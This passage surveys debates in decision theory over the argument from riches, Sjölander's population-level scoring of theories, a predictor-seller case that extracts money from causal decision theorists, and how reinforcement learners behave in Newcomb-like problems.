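Wells also turns the argument from riches against EDT. A fair coin decides whether a box contains a $6,000 check or a $4,000 invoice. The player can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for the same box. A predictor has forecast whether she will pay, and has set a light as follows:

- on, if the box contains the check and the forecast is that she won't pay;
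- off, if the box contains the invoice and the forecast is that she will pay;
- on or off at random in the other two cases.

She can look at the light for nothing, or pay $2,000 to decide without seeing it. If the predictor is perfect, EDT values her options after she looks as follows:

| | Pay for the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

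An evidential theorist would therefore pay $3,000 for the box whatever she saw. She can foresee this, so she pays $2,000 not to look and then takes the box for free, losing $1,000 a game on average. A causal theorist looks, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 a game. In the causal graph, the light is a collider between the coin and the forecast, so seeing it makes the player's choice evidence about the coin.

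The same coin decides what everyone gets, so unequal opportunities can't explain the difference. Wells concludes that EDT gives bad advice. In *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb’s Problem and Elsewhere* (2020), Ahmed replies that the example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidential theorists do at least as well as causal theorists in each. According to Weatherson, Ahmed objects partly that the players start in different situations, because each knows which theory she will follow later. Weatherson answers that the players in Newcomb's problem differ in the same way, since one expects a full box and the other an empty one. If that difference makes a comparison unfair, then doing worse than one-boxers doesn't count against two-boxers either.

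Weatherson's own game avoids the complaint. A player sees how a fair coin lands and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has predicted her strategy but can't see the coin, then guesses how it landed. After heads, every plausible theory tells her to say "Up", which pays 40 if the demon guesses correctly and 400 if it doesn't. After tails, EDT tells her to say "Down", which almost certainly pays 44, while people who say "Up" average 34. But a player who follows this advice reveals the coin to the demon, so she never gets the 400, and she averages 42. A causal theory that Gallow has defended tells her to say "Up" after tails too. The demon then has to guess at random, and she averages 127. (Other causal theories, which agree about Newcomb's problem, give different advice here.)

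If the prize were less than 60 instead of 400, EDT's followers would do better, although neither theory's advice would change. The theories differ only on what to do after tails, when the prize is no longer available. Weatherson concludes that evidential theorists can't coherently use the argument from riches, because the argument depends on which theory would have been best to adopt at the start, while under EDT the player should consider only what can still happen.

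### Imposing a theory on a population

The claim that someone would do better with a different theory is causal, so we need to know what else would change along with the theory. With Neal's statistical predictor, for example, one-boxers make far more than two-boxers on average. But if we converted every two-boxer to EDT after the predictor had filled the boxes, each would get $1,000 less, because the conversion wouldn't change the categories the predictor uses.

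Sjölander builds this causal question into a measure of performance. Suppose a policy-maker could make everyone in a population follow a decision theory d, perhaps through education. The theory's score is the average utility that would result:

E[U | do(D = d)]

Here D is the variable for the theory a person follows. Sjölander's main results need two assumptions:

1. Each theory's followers have correct beliefs about the quantity it tells them to maximise.
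2. The theory affects their utility only through the act it leads them to choose.

Under the first assumption, all followers of CDT choose the same act because they all maximise the same population average, and the same is true of EDT. If the second assumption also holds, CDT scores at least as well as EDT, because a theory that makes everyone choose act a scores E[U | do(A = a)], and CDT selects the act for which this is highest. With the earlier figures for the smoking lesion, imposing CDT would give an average of $501,000 and imposing EDT $500,000.

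Sjölander also proposes *personal decision theory*, under which each agent should maximise her own utility instead of a population average. Suppose that 60 percent of people would be happy only if they smoked, and the other 40 percent only if they didn't. If everyone follows CDT in Sjölander's sense, they all smoke, and 60 percent end up happy. Under personal decision theory, each person does what suits her, and everyone ends up happy.

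Under the two assumptions, no theory scores higher than personal decision theory. This is hardly surprising, because the first assumption requires every agent to know exactly what she would get from each act. Most causal theorists would already tell an agent to use whatever she knows about herself, and Sjölander suspects that some authors have always meant CDT this way.

### When the theory affects the forecast

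Newcomb's problem can violate the second assumption, because the predictor may pick up signs of the theory a person follows:

theory → act → payoff

theory → forecast → payoff

Suppose the probability of a two-boxing forecast would rise by Δ if the population followed CDT instead of EDT. Under CDT, everyone would gain the $1,000 in the transparent box but lose Δ × $1,000,000 on average. CDT therefore scores higher only if Δ is less than $1,000/$1,000,000, or 0.001. Personal decision theory also recommends two-boxing, and Sjölander assumes that it would lead to the same forecasts as CDT, so the two theories score the same.

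If the forecast depends only on things the theory doesn't affect, Δ is zero and CDT's followers get $1,000 more than EDT's. If the predictor would be right about 99 percent of the people who adopted either theory, Δ is 0.98, and EDT's followers average $990,000 while CDT's average $11,000. When Δ is between these values, followers of a theory that prescribes choosing at random can do best, as they did with Neal's predictor, which used the majority result of three simulations.

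Both sides have reasons to reject this measure. A causal theorist can accept that EDT would be the better theory to teach when Δ is large, but deny that this makes one-boxing rational once the predictor has filled the boxes.

An evidential theorist can object that Sjölander's measure is based on the causal theorist's view of what matters. It scores theories by the effects of imposing them, and under the two assumptions CDT maximises that same quantity. If we instead scored theories by E[U | D = d], the average among people who already follow them, EDT could score higher than CDT even when Δ is zero.

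The EDT followers in the smoking example also overlook that the lesion does not influence their own smoking. In Sjölander's model, a follower's theory and beliefs determine what she does, and the lesion affects neither. It influences smoking only among people who follow other theories. Someone who knew that she followed EDT and understood the model would therefore not treat her own smoking as a sign of the lesion, so she would smoke. This reasoning is close to the tickle defence.

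The comparison also depends on how many people we convert. In the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, converting both players from EDT to CDT lowers each player's payoff from 2 to 1, but converting only one raises her payoff from 2 to 3. Sjölander considers only agents who act independently of one another, and leaves interactions between agents to later work.

### A seller who can predict the buyer

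A two-boxer who leaves with $1,000 has not lost money, but Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, describe a case in which a causal decision theorist pays to play and loses money on average. They point out that any theory does badly in a problem that rewards people for using a rival theory, but that losing money is harder to excuse when the agent could have declined to play.

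A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday she put $3 in each box she predicted he wouldn't buy. They both believe her predictions are right 75 percent of the time. If he buys a box, the chance that it contains the money is only 25 percent. His expected payoff is then 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, so under EDT he should buy nothing.

CDT uses the probabilities he had before choosing. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy box 1, box 2 or nothing:

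- Box 1 is full with probability p₀ + p₂.
- Box 2 is full with probability p₀ + p₁.

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box has a probability of at least one half of being full. According to CDT, buying that box has an expected value of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the buyer takes it. Once he has paid, he expects it to be empty and wishes he had bought the other.

Oesterheld and Conitzer turn this into a guaranteed loss by adding an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and holds the sale on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer can't commit to buying nothing on Tuesday. He foresees that he will buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so under CDT he pays to cancel. He could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

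The seller needs to predict the buyer only slightly better than chance. This matters because a causal theorist might reply that nobody could predict the buyer well enough. If the seller were right 60 percent of the time and the prizes were $2.20 instead of $3, a buyer following CDT would still expect to gain at least 10 cents from one of the boxes, but would lose 12 cents on average. People are often at least this predictable. By October 2020, one online program for playing rock-paper-scissors had reportedly won 61 percent more rounds than it lost, out of about 2.2 million.

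The buyer would gain 50 cents on average if he chose a box by tossing a coin that the seller couldn't predict. But CDT never strictly prefers tossing the coin to buying the box that looks better. The seller could also watch for a coin and empty both boxes if she saw one. As in Death in Damascus, deliberating until both options look equally good is no substitute for an unpredictable coin.

Another reply is that CDT can reasonably give different advice at different times, as it does before and after Newcomb's predictor makes its forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that the advice changes in Newcomb's problem because what the agent can influence changes. In the buyer's case, the prediction comes before both choices, and nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday to justify a change of view. If the buyer chose a whole policy on Monday, he would refuse to pay the 20 cents, but this wouldn't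 help him when there is only one choice to make.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider letting him use several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the set least favourable to it. Each box would then be judged by a set on which it is probably empty, so he would buy neither. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that is worth $1,000 more whichever set he uses. This seems to be the best repair for someone who wants to keep two-boxing, but it gives up the idea that a rational agent has a single probability for each state.

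The buyer's loss also depends on whether the seller's predictions respond to his decision theory. Suppose her predictions relied only on traits that his theory doesn't affect. If a whole population switched to CDT and knew how often each box was full, everyone would buy the box that was full more often. They would gain at least 50 cents each on average, and the seller would no longer be right 75 percent of the time. The example therefore needs a seller who can still predict causal theorists after they have worked out what to do. This is easy to arrange if the buyer is a computer program and the seller has its code.

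### Learning agents

A reinforcement learner tries different acts and comes to favour those that earn the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) describes standard reinforcement learners in versions of Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma. They learned the acts with the highest expected utility, because in those settings their training rewarded something close to that.

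In 2021 James Bell and colleagues showed that this doesn't always work when the rewards depend on the learner's policy. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) summarises their finding that learners that estimate the value of each act can settle only on ratifiable policies and may never find the best policy.

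A small version of Newcomb's problem shows why. Suppose the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the learner's probability of one-boxing and fills the opaque box with the same probability, using a separate random draw. If the learner one-boxes 90 percent of the time, one-boxing earns $9 on average and two-boxing earns $10. The learner therefore shifts towards two-boxing, and the predictor fills the opaque box less often. Two-boxing still earns $1 more on average, so the shift continues until the learner earns about $1 a round, when it could have had $10 by always one-boxing.

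If the predictor instead foresaw each act, the learner would record $10 for one-boxing and $1 for two-boxing, and would learn to take one box. The same algorithm can therefore learn to choose like a causal theorist or an evidential theorist, depending on what the predictor foresees.

Aryal and colleagues tested an agent that compares whole policies and chooses the one with the best worst-case expected payoff. They used the same two sums and a predictor that reads the policy with varying accuracy. The agent took one box when the accuracy was above 55 percent and both boxes when it was below. This is the best policy at each level of accuracy, and updateless CDT would recommend it too. The agent didn't have to learn it from experience, because the researchers gave it the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy. Their experiments in which the agent did learn had no predictor.
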